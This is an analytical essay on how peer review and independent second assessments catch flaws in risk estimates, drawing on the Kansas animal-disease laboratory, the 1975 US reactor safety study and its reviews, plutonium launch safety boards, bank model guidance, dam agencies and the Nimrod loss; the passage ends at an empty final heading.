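The model multiplied its inputs, so errors from choices that might each seem minor would compound. If three inputs were each ten times too low, the result would be 1,000 times too low, which is nearly the whole gap between the two assessments.

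Errors do much less damage when some are too high and others too low. If each of the three inputs is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, the result is off by only a factor of ten three times out of four. The assessors described their values as conservative, meaning that they erred toward overstating the risk, but the reviewers found that the values for everyday operations tended to understate it, so few of the errors would cancel out.

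The assessors mainly reported chance variation and didn't systematically examine their own lack of knowledge. A proper sensitivity analysis would have shown how much each doubtful value affected the results. They also calculated separate results for a low, a middle and a high amount of virus and averaged them with weights of 5%, 90% and 5%, a method the reviewers called ad hoc.

For example, suppose the middle amount is 10 units, with a 5% chance of less than 1 and a 5% chance of more than 100. The weighted sum is 0.05 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 100, or about 14. If the logarithm of the amount follows a bell curve, the true average is about 27, because the rare amounts above 100 can be far above it. The shortcut then misses about half of the risk.

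The reviewers also often couldn't follow the calculations. Values in the text conflicted with values in the tables, and the section on economic losses didn't include enough information to repeat the analysis. As a result, nobody outside the project could work out the size of the other errors, though these problems don't themselves raise or lower the estimate. The reviewers had four months and hundreds of inputs to check, so they closely examined only a sample of the event trees.

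The laboratory will also have rooms for the most dangerous viruses, which can kill people and have no treatment. The assessors considered only work with large animals there, in effect treating everything else in those rooms as free of risk. The department said it thought the first review had asked for this, but the National Research Council replied that the department had misunderstood. For the Nipah virus, which infects pigs and people, the assessors assumed that an outbreak would affect 71,400 animals. That figure is the average of 14 outbreaks but is not close to the number for any of them, because farmers and officials culled more than a million pigs in one outbreak and none in the other 13.

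### Tornadoes and earthquakes

The reviewers thought that the assessors had overstated the natural hazards. A low building like this one is mostly vulnerable to fast shaking, but the assessors used slower shaking, which made the chance of a damaging earthquake about 20 times too high. They also underestimated the building's strength. For tornadoes, they assumed that no virus would escape in winds up to 228 miles per hour and that all of it would escape at about 260 to 280, without analysing how the structure would fail. They left natural disasters out of the section on the most dangerous viruses, although they had ranked them as the biggest threat to the rest of the building.

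Whether the errors roughly cancel depends on their sizes. The next table applies two corrections to the second assessment. One is a twentyfold cut, which is the reviewers' figure for the earthquake hazard, applied here to tornadoes as well. The other is a thousandfold increase, which three tenfold biases would require.

| Correction | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 46,000 |
| Natural hazards 20 times less likely | 1 in 480,000 |
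| Everyday accidents 1,000 times more likely | 1 in 950 |
| Both | 1 in 970 |

With both corrections, natural hazards add little to the risk, and human error is again the main danger, as the department and the reviewers believed in 2010. Criticizing the earthquake figures also makes the reviewers more credible, since a panel that only wanted to make the laboratory look dangerous would have left those figures alone.

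### The assessment and the building

In the second review, the National Research Council concluded that the new assessment was technically inadequate in critical respects and an insufficient basis for judging the risk. It also called the assessment a substantial improvement and commended the department and its contractors. It found the list of 142 events nearly complete and the tornado analysis state of the art.

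Despite the errors in the risk calculation, the unfinished building design seemed sound to the reviewers and appeared to meet international standards, and its designers had experience with such laboratories. But a good design doesn't show that the risk is 1 in 46,000, and the reviewers pointed out that the assessment would hold only if the laboratory had enough money to run as planned. It also relied on better disease surveillance and emergency plans that officials had not yet developed but expected to have by 2020.

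The department responded to the first review mostly by changing its plans. Pendell, Marsh and colleagues (2015), in *Economic Assessment of FMDv Releases from the National Bio and Agro Defense Facility*, report that it used the 2010 assessment to alter the design, working procedures, staff training and emergency planning. The original design could withstand winds of 90 miles per hour, and the later one 228. When the second assessment came out, its supporters credited such changes for the lower risk, according to Kansas Public Radio. Kansas politicians did not see the second review as a reason to delay. The state's governor and two senators issued a joint statement the same day, which Agri-Pulse (2012) reported as a call for construction.

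### What was built

Workers broke ground on the laboratory in 2015. Its cost rose from a first estimate of $451 million to a final $1.25 billion. According to Newsday, department officials said part of the increase came from design changes to make a release less likely. The two departments held an opening ceremony in May 2023, and Homeland Security handed the building to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) in February 2024.

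The Kansas laboratory still can't do the work it was built for. The USDA Office of Inspector General (2026) reported in July that Homeland Security had not properly configured the laboratory to house animals for high-level research, or properly commissioned it, which means testing that the finished systems work as designed. The office also found that USDA had accepted the laboratory without a complete commissioning report. It put the total financial impact at $78.4 million by April 2026.

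The defects include problems with sealing rooms and keeping the air supply continuous, according to KSAL's *Animal Disease Facility Still Not Fully Operational*. Laboratories have four safety levels, and this one is operating only the lowest two. USDA says the third will open by the end of 2026 and has given no date for the fourth. Live foot-and-mouth virus requires the third level, so the 50-year period in both estimates has not begun. Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas said in August that further delays "cannot be tolerated", according to the Salina Post's *Moran responds to negative National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility report* (2026). USDA has said the laboratory will not get permission to work with the most tightly controlled pathogens until it meets all the requirements.

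Containment depends on sealed rooms and a steady air supply. Inspections of the building found that a room leaked, which no reviewer could have learned from reading a risk assessment in 2012, years before the room was built.

### The missing number

Because Congress withheld the money, the department had to respond to the reviews. It produced a second, more thorough assessment that it might never have commissioned otherwise, and it strengthened the building in the meantime. Congress also learned that the risk described as "extremely low" had been estimated at 70%, and later that it shouldn't rely on the second assessment's estimate of 0.11%.

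But the arrangement gave the assessors a reason to look for a lower risk estimate, because the 2011 law required an assessment describing how to "significantly reduce risks" from a department that needed the money to build. The reviewers suspected that the mask rule, which foot-and-mouth specialists considered unnecessary, was included because of the first assessment's result.

Neither review supplied a better estimate. The second committee's instructions ruled out an independent evaluation of the laboratory's safety and did not ask for a separate risk assessment. The committee could say that the estimated risk was too low for everyday work and too high for natural hazards, but it could not provide corrected figures. Congress had estimates of the annual risk ranging from 1 in 42 to 1 in 46,000, with no assurance that the true risk fell within that range.

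Past escapes suggest that the lower figure needed far more support than it had. Pendell and colleagues cite 14 known or suspected releases of foot-and-mouth virus from laboratories worldwide over about 50 years. At an annual rate of 1 in 46,000 per laboratory, that many releases would be expected only if the world had about 13,000 such laboratories, compared with about a dozen at a rate of 1 in 42. If there were 50, each released the virus about once in 180 years on average, and the Kansas laboratory would have to be some 260 times safer to match the second assessment's estimate. A large improvement is plausible, because many of those laboratories were older and had weaker protections. But the assessors would have had to show why the Kansas laboratory would be so much safer, and the reviewers had asked them to look for this kind of evidence from comparable laboratories.

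The missing number mattered for the choice of site. If an outbreak costs $9 billion to $50 billion, a yearly risk of 2.4% means an expected loss of about $210 million to $1.2 billion a year. Avoiding most of that could well repay the extra cost of keeping the virus on an island. At a yearly risk of 1 in 46,000, the expected loss is between $200,000 and $1.1 million a year, and avoiding it would cover little of that extra cost. A separate team with access to the drawings and more than four months to work might have narrowed the range, but Congress didn't commission one in either law.

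## What did peer review change in the American reactor studies?

Congress never received a corrected risk estimate for the Kansas laboratory, because nobody had the job of making one. American reactor regulators had a similar dispute in the 1970s, and the review of their first big study also produced no corrected estimate. But they later commissioned a second study, which covered the first study's two reactors and three others, and had that reviewed too.

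### The 1975 study and its summary

Norman Rasmussen's *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400, began in 1972 under the Atomic Energy Commission and was published by the NRC in 1975. It involved some 60 people and cost about four million dollars.

Rasmussen's team analysed two reactors in detail, one of each main American type, and extended the results to the 100 reactors they expected to be running by about 1980. Their estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years meant a chance of 1 in 200 a year for all 100. They expected the most likely core melt to kill nobody and to do less than $1 million of damage outside the plant. Their error range for the probabilities was a factor of five either way. (Weinberg later gave the range for core melts as a factor of ten.)

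Few people read the whole study, but many read its executive summary, which compared reactors with other dangers:

| Cause | One person's chance of death per year |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2 million |
| Accidents at 100 reactors | 1 in 5 billion |

According to the summary, 100 reactors together had a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing 1,000 people, about the same as a meteorite.

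These comparisons counted only early deaths, meaning those within about a year of an accident, as a footnote disclosed. By the study's own figures, an accident with a chance of one in a million per reactor-year would cause fewer than ten early deaths, but about 170 extra cancers a year for a few decades, or roughly 5,000 in all. With 100 reactors, accidents at least that bad would cause an average of half a cancer a year. The figure of 1 in 5 billion, applied to the 15 million people living near reactors, implies only 0.003 early deaths a year. Counting the cancers therefore raises the expected toll more than a hundredfold. Car accidents killed 4,200 people a year in the same areas, so the order of the table stays the same, but the gap is much smaller than the table showed.

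### Too high or too low?

Congressman Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, wrote to the agency with misgivings about the study, particularly its summary. In July 1977 the NRC set up a seven-member review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis. Some members had criticised the study and others had defended it. One member, Robert Budnitz, took a senior job in the NRC's research office a month before the group reported, though Lewis wrote that the commissioners had never tried to influence the work.

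Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not say whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that its error bounds, a factor of five, were "greatly understated". They did not have time to produce another figure.

Their clearest example concerned control rods, which slide into a reactor's core to stop the chain reaction. Rasmussen's team wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. One rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, all three fail once in a trillion attempts (10⁻¹²). If one rod failure in a hundred disables every rod, the figure is one in a million (10⁻⁶). The team didn't know how closely the failures were linked, so they multiplied the two figures and took the square root:

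√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

The geometric mean of the two models' figures is one in a billion (10⁻⁹). Using it as the estimate is valid if the logarithm of the true probability follows a bell curve and the two models lie equally far from its centre. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to believe either condition, and wrote that the arbitrariness "boggles the mind". If the probability itself follows a bell curve, the estimate is the ordinary average of the two figures, about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500 times higher.

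The square root also gives the optimistic model far too much influence. Dividing the lower figure by a million would divide the answer by a thousand, although nobody believed even the original figure.

Correcting this reasoning may have changed the final result by much less than a factor of 500. NRC staff later estimated how likely the whole shutdown system was to fail, based on one failure in 659 reactor-years, which operators of an American-designed reactor in Germany had found during a test. With monthly tests, such a fault would go unnoticed for two weeks on average, so the system would be unavailable about 6 of every 100,000 times it was needed. This is only four or five times the 1975 estimate.

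A second example came from the March 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which disabled many supposedly independent safety systems. Rasmussen's team later calculated that the fire had a 1 in 300 chance of melting the core. One input was the time at which the last four pressure-relief valves failed, five and a half hours into the fire. The valves failed because they ran on compressed air and the air ran out, but the team treated the failure as equally likely at every moment and got a 63% probability that it would have come earlier. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same formula, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

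Other errors were smaller or harder to settle. The team fitted nearly all its data to one type of curve, which probably misstated the results by a factor of two or three at most. The estimated number of cancers depended on whether radiation adds a fixed risk or multiplies a person's normal risk, which rises with age. If it multiplies the risk of every type of cancer for life, the study's estimate was four times too low. Lewis and colleagues were also unconvinced that fires and earthquakes contributed as little as the team claimed.

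Some errors had made reactors look more dangerous than they were. The team had "smoothed" its results by adding 10% of the probability of each category of radioactive release to the categories next to it, which raised the estimated risk. Lewis and colleagues called this "plain wrong" and said it would have caused an outcry if it had lowered the risk. They thought the study had probably also given operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency, as the staff at Browns Ferry had done. Partly because of these errors, the group couldn't tell whether the study's overall risk estimate was too high or too low.

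### What the reviewers wanted to keep

Lewis and colleagues considered event trees and fault trees sound, and told the NRC to use them more widely and faster. The trees had already helped the study identify a problem with check valves, which stop water from flowing backward, as the largest contributor to core melts at one of the two reactors. The problem had since received attention at the reactors concerned. The group complained that the NRC's research and regulation had not caught up with the study's findings on small pipe breaks, routine upsets and human errors.

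The reviewers recommended using absolute probabilities only where there was enough data, and stating bounds or the limits of knowledge elsewhere. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had shown. Other members had a "nagging uncertainty" that an important accident sequence would still turn up.

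### How the staff had answered its critics

The study had already been through one peer review. Rasmussen's team circulated a draft in August 1974, received about 90 letters and replied to them in an appendix. Lewis and colleagues found that process defective because reviewers had little time to comment and many of the people competent to do so worked for the reactor industry. The report was also nearly a foot thick and had no index, and reviewers had trouble tracing any calculation from beginning to end.

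The study team's replies to its critics were often defensive. Several critics had asked the team to label the deaths in the summary's charts as "early fatalities", but it never did. When others raised the danger of contaminated groundwater, the team answered that radioactive strontium in a small river would stay well below the permitted concentration. Lewis and colleagues repeated the calculation with the study's own numbers and got a concentration ten times the limit. To defend its fault trees, the team had presented 50 cases in which predicted failure rates came within a factor of four of observed rates, but it didn't mention that these cases involved simple devices such as switches and meters.

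One reviewer told the group that his company had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and that 34 remained in the final version. His own breakdown suggests that closer to 27 remained, still more than half.

The group blamed the critics as well. In reactor safety, they wrote, a "peer comment" had come to mean anything that anybody wrote about anything, so responsible comments got lost among the rest. They thought this helped explain a "siege mentality" among some NRC staff. That mentality may explain the tone of the replies, but it hardly excuses the strontium calculation, which anyone on the team could have checked in a few minutes.

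### January to March 1979

In 1975 the NRC called the study "a soundly based and impressive work". On 18 January 1979 the agency's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a new policy statement. In it, the commissioners withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary, agreed that the peer review had been inadequate, and said they no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. They also supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulation.

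Under the instructions, staff could use the study to compare designs and rank accident sequences if they considered the criticisms, but they could not make its probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision. They also had to find out which past decisions had relied on the study and send the Lewis report to everyone known to have received the original study.

This was a fair reading of the review, but people remembered it as a rejection. A later committee, whose account James Taylor (1990) forwarded in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, wrote that the NRC had in effect rejected the study and told its staff to avoid the method. The instructions Hendrie enclosed about the method were nearly the opposite. The committee may have been describing how the staff interpreted them. Staff had good reason to avoid the subject just after the agency had disowned its most famous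 risk estimate.

Ten weeks after the statement, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island during a routine upset, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The accident combined a small loss of coolant, a routine upset and human error, the three things Lewis and colleagues had accused the NRC of neglecting six months earlier. The presidential commission that investigated found that the accident was of the type the 1975 study had rated most probable for a similar reactor. According to the committee's account in Taylor, this reversed the NRC's policy on risk assessment.

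The Three Mile Island accident supported the study's ranking of dangers much better than its estimate of 1 in 20,000. It also counted against the reviewers' suspicion that the study gave operators too little credit, because the operators made matters worse. Lewis and colleagues had listed that possibility too, and had admitted that nobody in their group was an expert on human error.

According to the same account, European regulators accepted the method more readily, without waiting for an accident, partly because British engineers under F. R. Farmer had used something similar for years. West Germany carried out its own study, and owners in Germany and Sweden changed their plants in response to such results.

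### The industry's reply

The nuclear industry agreed with most of the Lewis report. For the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the consulting firm Science Applications compared the report with two earlier industry critiques and found disagreement on only two matters: the failure of a reactor to shut down during an upset, and whether the study's numbers were too high or too low. The firm concluded that the study's mean was most likely too high by a factor of 12, and at worst too low by a factor of less than 4, and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

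The industry and the independent reviewers both thought Rasmussen's team had been far too confident. A factor of five either way is a 25-fold range from bottom to top. If the factor of 13 applies to that whole range, the range becomes about 325-fold.

The factor of 12 is harder to accept, at least for core melts. It would lower the study's rate from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 240,000 per reactor-year. At that rate, the chance of a core melt in the roughly 700 reactor-years up to the Three Mile Island accident was about 0.3%. At four times the study's rate, the most the firm allowed for, the chance was about 13%. The factor may be more plausible for deaths, because the containment at Three Mile Island held and little radioactivity escaped.

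### Five plants and a second round of reviewers

The NRC's successor study, *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150), reported separate results for five plants and did not extend them to the whole industry. Rasmussen's team had often filled gaps with its own judgement, without always saying so. The new study's organisers put the disputed questions to panels of outside experts and recorded their reasoning. They then drew thousands of values from the resulting ranges and ran them through the calculation, which gave each plant a spread of results as well as an average. They also analysed fires and earthquakes at two of the plants. For earthquakes, they reported separate results using the rival hazard estimates from Livermore and EPRI, so readers could see how much the choice of estimate affected the results.

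These changes address several of the Lewis report's criticisms, and a square-root rule no longer hides disagreement between models. But the wider ranges are only as reliable as the judgment of the experts who supply them, and for some questions about molten cores there was little evidence to check that judgment against.

The NRC also had the study reviewed more thoroughly. A panel under William Kastenberg, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, examined the first draft. In June 1989 the NRC appointed a committee of nine, chaired by Herbert Kouts, a member of the Lewis group, to examine the second. Three of the nine came from German, Swedish and British organisations. The committee met NRC staff and contractors in public, and its members worked without pay. This time the committee, not the NRC staff, had the task of judging whether the second draft had dealt adequately with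 the comments on the first.

The committee and a separate committee of the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, both recommended that the NRC publish the study as soon as possible. Kouts and his colleagues thought the most important use of such a study was to find a particular plant's weak points and estimate how much safer the plant would be without them. The owner of the Zion plant in Illinois, for example, had already committed to changes that would make some of the worst accident sequences less frequent. Taylor, who headed the NRC's staff, said the main additions to the final version would be these changes, updated chapters on what the results meant, and more technical detail on some disputed issues. None of this required a new analysis of all five plants, which suggests that most of the corrections to the study came before the second review.

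The two committees' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Leo LeSage of Argonne National Laboratory chaired one and sat on the other. Rasmussen was also on the Kouts committee, whose report compared the new results with his own from 1975, and Kastenberg helped judge how well the staff had responded to his panel. Kastenberg was probably the best person to know what his panel had meant, but the overlap is another sign of how few people could review a reactor PRA.

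### Peer review of a single plant

In 1979 the commissioners promised to make effective peer review an integral part of the NRC's work on risk. Most peer review now takes place outside the agency. When a plant's owner wants to use a PRA to support a request to the NRC, a team of reviewers first checks the PRA against the engineering societies' standard. The reviewers can't have worked on the PRA, and they commonly come from other plant owners and consulting firms. They typically spend about a week at the plant or the owner's offices and write up each requirement that the PRA fails to meet. The owner then has to fix each shortfall or explain why it doesn't affect the decision.

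The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.200 sets out what the staff will accept. If the PRA has passed such a review, the staff can concentrate on the key assumptions and the reviewers' findings instead of examining the whole model. Reviewing against a standard avoids two of the problems that Lewis and colleagues described. Reviewers know what to look for, so their comments don't get lost among general arguments about nuclear power, and their findings are specific, so an owner can't easily answer them with a vague reply. The third problem remains, because most of the competent reviewers still work for the industry, and the NRC arguably depends on them more than before.

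The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is the main standing source of outside advice. Its members write public letters to the commissioners, and the committee can keep returning to a problem for years.

Executive Order 14300, issued in May 2025 to reform the NRC, required the agency to cut the committee's personnel and functions to the legal minimum. It also required the committee to focus its licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The president can't abolish the committee by order, and it was still criticising the NRC's draft licensing rules in 2026. There is a good case for reviewing a tenth identical reactor less thoroughly than the first, but someone has to decide what is noteworthy before the review takes place. The 1975 study's most useful findings were about check valves, small pipe breaks and ordinary human error, which few people at the time would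 have considered novel.

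## What does peer review miss, and when does a separate assessment add more?

The reviewers of the American reactor studies worked mostly from documents, as peer reviewers usually do, and some mistakes are much easier to see in a document than others. In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) list 78 possible flaws in risk assessments. They drew the list from academic criticism, official guidance, their own experience as reviewers, and nine published peer reviews, including the Lewis report and a review of NASA's risk management after the loss of *Challenger*.

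### What a reader can find

The catalogue has four levels. An assessment reaches a level only if it has none of the flaws in the levels below.

| Level | Condition of the assessment | A typical flaw at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody can reconstruct how the assessors did it | The report doesn't define the system's boundary |
| 2 | Errors outweigh the uncertainty under study | The assessors left out human error |
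| 3 | Errors are about as large as that uncertainty | The assessors treated linked failures as independent |
| 4 | Competent experts can still disagree with it | The assessors relied on a disputed study |

A careful reader can find most Level 1 flaws by noticing what is missing, and can also catch contradictions. In one report that Rae and colleagues describe, the assessors called a hazard acceptable because of a safeguard and referred to another section for the details. According to that section, engineers had abandoned the safeguard and had no replacement.

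Absurd results are easy to spot too. Rae and colleagues found an estimate that a mechanical containment system would fail once in 10⁷² demands, because the assessors had assumed that its twelve restraining bolts would fail independently. Twelve independent bolts would give that number if each failed once in a million demands. But if one in a hundred of those bolt failures had a cause that broke all twelve, the system would fail about once in 100 million demands. Any reviewer would question 10⁷², but the same mistake in the two-pump reactor gives an accident frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, which looks reasonable.

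Rae and colleagues say that, in their experience, mishandled dependence is the most common flaw in probability calculations. Yet only one of the nine peer reviews, the Lewis report, mentioned it, and only two mentioned incorrect calculations. Six criticized the assessors for not considering their own lack of knowledge, which a reader can notice simply because the assessment doesn't discuss it. So reviewers may be better at finding omissions than at finding errors inside the calculation. The evidence is thin, because nobody knows how many of the nine assessments contained each flaw, and several were about substances in food or water, where there were no mechanical parts that could fail together.

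None of the nine reviews reported that the assessors had answered the wrong question, for instance by setting the scope too narrowly, although Rae and colleagues have seen this happen. The agency that requests a review usually sets the questions, so reviewers may take the scope for granted or have no authority to challenge it.

Omitted accident scenarios are probably the hardest flaw to find, because there is no test for whether a list of hazards is complete. Rae and colleagues cite a study that compared hazard analyses for several chemical plants with the plants' later accident records. The analysts had missed a significant number of hazards, and did best with physical failures and worst with management and design problems. A reviewer with the same engineering background may well have the same strengths and weaknesses.

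What reviewers find also depends on who they are. When several experts reviewed an American assessment of gluten in food, one mainly reported Level 1 flaws and another mainly Level 4 flaws. So using several reviewers helps, but Rae and colleagues found little evidence on how well expert review works overall. They also note that their catalogue may omit flaws that peer review can't detect.

### What a second estimate adds

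Suppose a reactor's operator submits a risk assessment that has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. The regulator hires an outside team to make a separate assessment, which also has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. The chance that both are flawed is

P(both flawed) = P(operator's flawed) × P(outside team's flawed | operator's flawed)

If the operator and the outside team are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the outside team is wrong in half of the cases where the operator is, that chance rises to 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%.

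| Chance that the outside assessment is flawed if the operator's is | Both flawed | Only one flawed | Neither flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% | 18% | 81% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 85% |
| 90% | 9% | 2% | 89% |

Flaws shared between assessments matter a great deal when the estimated risk is very low. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance if the safety argument is flawed and almost none if it is sound. If the operator's assessment has a 1 in 10 chance of being flawed, the overall chance of catastrophe is about 1 in 10,000. A fully independent second assessment could reduce this to 1 in 100,000, but one that shares half of the operator's flaws could reduce it only to 1 in 20,000.

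Those reductions assume that the regulator finds out who is wrong whenever the two assessments disagree. When only one assessment is flawed, half the time it is the outside team's, so the regulator can't simply adopt the outside figure. It needs enough time and access to work out why the two differ. In the European ammonia exercise, much of the disagreement about a ruptured pipe disappeared once the teams agreed on how long the pipe was.

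A peer review that finds half of all serious flaws would also leave a 5% chance of an undetected one. It would be as good at catching flaws as a second assessment that shares half of them, and much cheaper. The second assessment is more useful when the likely flaws are ones that reading can't reveal, such as a missing scenario or a coding error. It is also more useful when the regulator needs a number, because reviewers who reject an estimate usually can't replace it, as Congress found with the Kansas laboratory.

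Shared data, methods and training make overlap more likely. Rae and colleagues suggest that commissioning several assessments from people with different backgrounds might be a cost-effective way to learn about a system's safety, even if the totals differ wildly. The outside team could reduce the overlap further by listing its own accident scenarios before seeing the operator's and by using different failure records where these exist. Both teams still need the same drawings, or they may assess different plants.

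### Launching plutonium

In December 2004 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued a bulletin requiring US federal agencies to have their influential scientific information peer reviewed. The strictest rules applied to assessments that were novel or controversial, or that could have an effect of more than $500 million in a year. For these, agencies generally couldn't use their own employees as reviewers and had to publish the reviewers' report with a written response. But an agency could still choose the reviewers and write the questions they were asked, and it didn't have to obtain a second estimate. The bulletin also exempted most decisions on individual licences and permits, which include many of the decisions where a rare catastrophe matters most.

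American launches of spacecraft carrying plutonium once had a more demanding check. The plutonium supplies heat and electricity, but an exploding rocket could scatter it. From the 1960s, the government set up a separate panel to review the safety of each such mission. John Fulton manages a group at Sandia National Laboratories that prepares many of the missions' safety reports. He said the panel used to run its own analyses to confirm the mission's, according to a transcript published by Federal News Network.

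In 2019 a presidential memorandum replaced these panels with a permanent board, the Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board. Helton, Garman and colleagues explain in *Overview of the Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board Playbook* that its members come from seven agencies and that it is "not tasked with repeating or conducting its own analysis". The board reviews the mission's safety report, recommends more analysis where it finds gaps, and reports to the head of the agency sponsoring the launch. Under the White House's *Presidential Memorandum on Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems*, the agency head normally also decides whether to approve a government launch of a reactor with low-enriched uranium. The agency head must consider the board's review but can approve the launch despite it.

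The sponsor also helps decide how the review works. The NASA administrator and the head of the agency requesting the review agree on its terms and cost, and for a NASA mission the administrator fills both roles. For commercial launches, the board gets involved only if the Secretary of Transportation asks.

The new arrangement has advantages. A permanent board can apply what it learned from one mission to the next, and it can point out gaps before the mission's analysts finish their work. Its reviewers also expect to stay available between their report and the launch, usually 6 to 12 months, in case the design changes. The panels may also have learned little from repeating the whole analysis for every launch of a familiar plutonium power source.

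The case for a second estimate is stronger for a new type of space reactor, because there is less experience to show which accidents matter. The board can adjust its review to how new a mission is, but the 2019 memorandum did not assign it to make its own estimate for either type. The money saved by dropping routine repeat analyses could have paid for separate estimates of the new designs.

### Challenging a bank's models

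American bank regulators have tried to specify what makes a critic useful. Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how many borrowers will default. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other regulators in April 2026, replaced guidance from 2011. It recommends "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed.

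Peer reviewers of public risk assessments often have no power over what happens next, so a reviewer can be right about a serious flaw without affecting the outcome.

The regulators also want banks to consider the combined risk from models that rely on the same data, assumptions or methods, since one error could affect them all. They also encourage banks to compare a model's predictions with actual outcomes. This works for ordinary loans, because borrowers default often enough to provide data, but it is much less useful for rare financial crises.

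Banks can use their own employees as challengers, so the people who build a model and the people who criticise it may work for the same managers. The guidance is also voluntary. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of the law. A challenger's standing therefore depends mostly on how willing the bank's managers are to hear criticism.

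### Three dam agencies and a proposal for audits

American federal agencies that own dams regulate themselves. After a spillway at California's Oroville Dam failed in 2017, Congress ordered an outside review of how three agencies assess the risk from dams: the Army Corps of Engineers and the Bureau of Reclamation, which own dams, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates privately and locally owned hydroelectric dams. Congress told the Corps, one of the agencies under review, to hire the reviewers.

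The result was *Independent External Peer Review of the Risk Policies and Methodologies* (France, Baecher and colleagues, 2020). The five reviewers came from the United States, the Netherlands and Australia, and some had worked on risk in other industries. They received the agencies' documents, questioned staff during a week of meetings, asked for more material and interviewed several people separately. The agencies could correct misunderstandings in the draft, but the reviewers kept control of their conclusions. The reviewers could also raise issues beyond their assigned questions, which reduces the danger of reviewing an answer to the wrong question.

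France and colleagues judged the general direction of all three programmes to be sound, but found many of the flaws that recur in other industries. The agencies needed better methods for linked failures, such as several of a dam's piers giving way in one earthquake. They also needed to account for human error and to use historical data instead of experts' guesses where possible. The reviewers found that a chart in the agencies' manual plotted its data incorrectly.

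These findings suggest that outsiders with good access can discover a lot without making a second estimate. But the reviewers examined methods rather than particular dams, so people living below a dam would not learn from the report whether the estimate for that dam was ten times too low. In the passage of law that France and colleagues quote, Congress didn't require the agencies to adopt the recommendations or explain why they hadn't.

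Shamoun and Calabrese (2015), in *On Objective Risk*, propose that third parties, such as university research centres, redo major federal risk assessments. They argue that an outside team can test whether the agency followed existing federal guidelines and National Research Council recommendations, even though nobody can directly test whether an assessment matches the true risk, which is unknown. The team would have to follow all the guidelines and recommendations, so that it couldn't pick the ones that suited it.

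Having a second team repeat the assessment under the same guidelines would be a good way to catch an agency that had chosen its studies selectively. It would be a weaker test of the guidelines themselves, because both teams would share any mistake in them. Shamoun and Calabrese claim that consistently following an unbiased procedure gives unbiased results. That is true on average if the procedure is unbiased, but a second team using the same procedure can't show that it is.

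The choice of which assessments to redo is a bigger problem for catastrophic risks. Shamoun and Calabrese would redo those that report a large reduction in risk, and therefore a large benefit from regulation. An agency that had wrongly dismissed a danger would report little or no benefit from reducing it, so the auditors would not choose its assessment. Their audits would therefore be more likely to find exaggerated risks than neglected ones. Selecting assessments by the size of the worst possible harm would correct this.

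### The Nimrod's independent adviser

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that touched an exposed hot pipe. He led the official inquiry, which reported in 2009.

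The aircraft had a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The defence company BAE Systems wrote the first two parts between 2001 and 2005, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team wrote the third, according to the inquiry's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. QinetiQ, another defence company, was the independent adviser. The inquiry called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that it had missed the key dangers, as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*.

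According to the inquiry (extract in Bruxelles2, 2009), the people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork. But a good record can't rule out a rare fire. There had also been a warning in November 2004, when a duct ruptured on another Nimrod while they were still working on the safety case.

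The inquiry held QinetiQ partly responsible, finding that it had never settled what its role was and had endorsed BAE Systems' work without reading the reports. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open, often with only vague recommendations for more work, so a reader would have had plenty to question. An adviser who read the first assessment and refused to endorse it might have been enough, so the failure isn't evidence that the Nimrod needed a second full assessment.

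The adviser may even have made matters worse, if the others took its endorsement to mean that somebody had checked. The Ministry later accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, including a new independent authority for military airworthiness, according to Haddon-Cave's (2009) statement, *Nimrod Review*.

### The case against a second assessment

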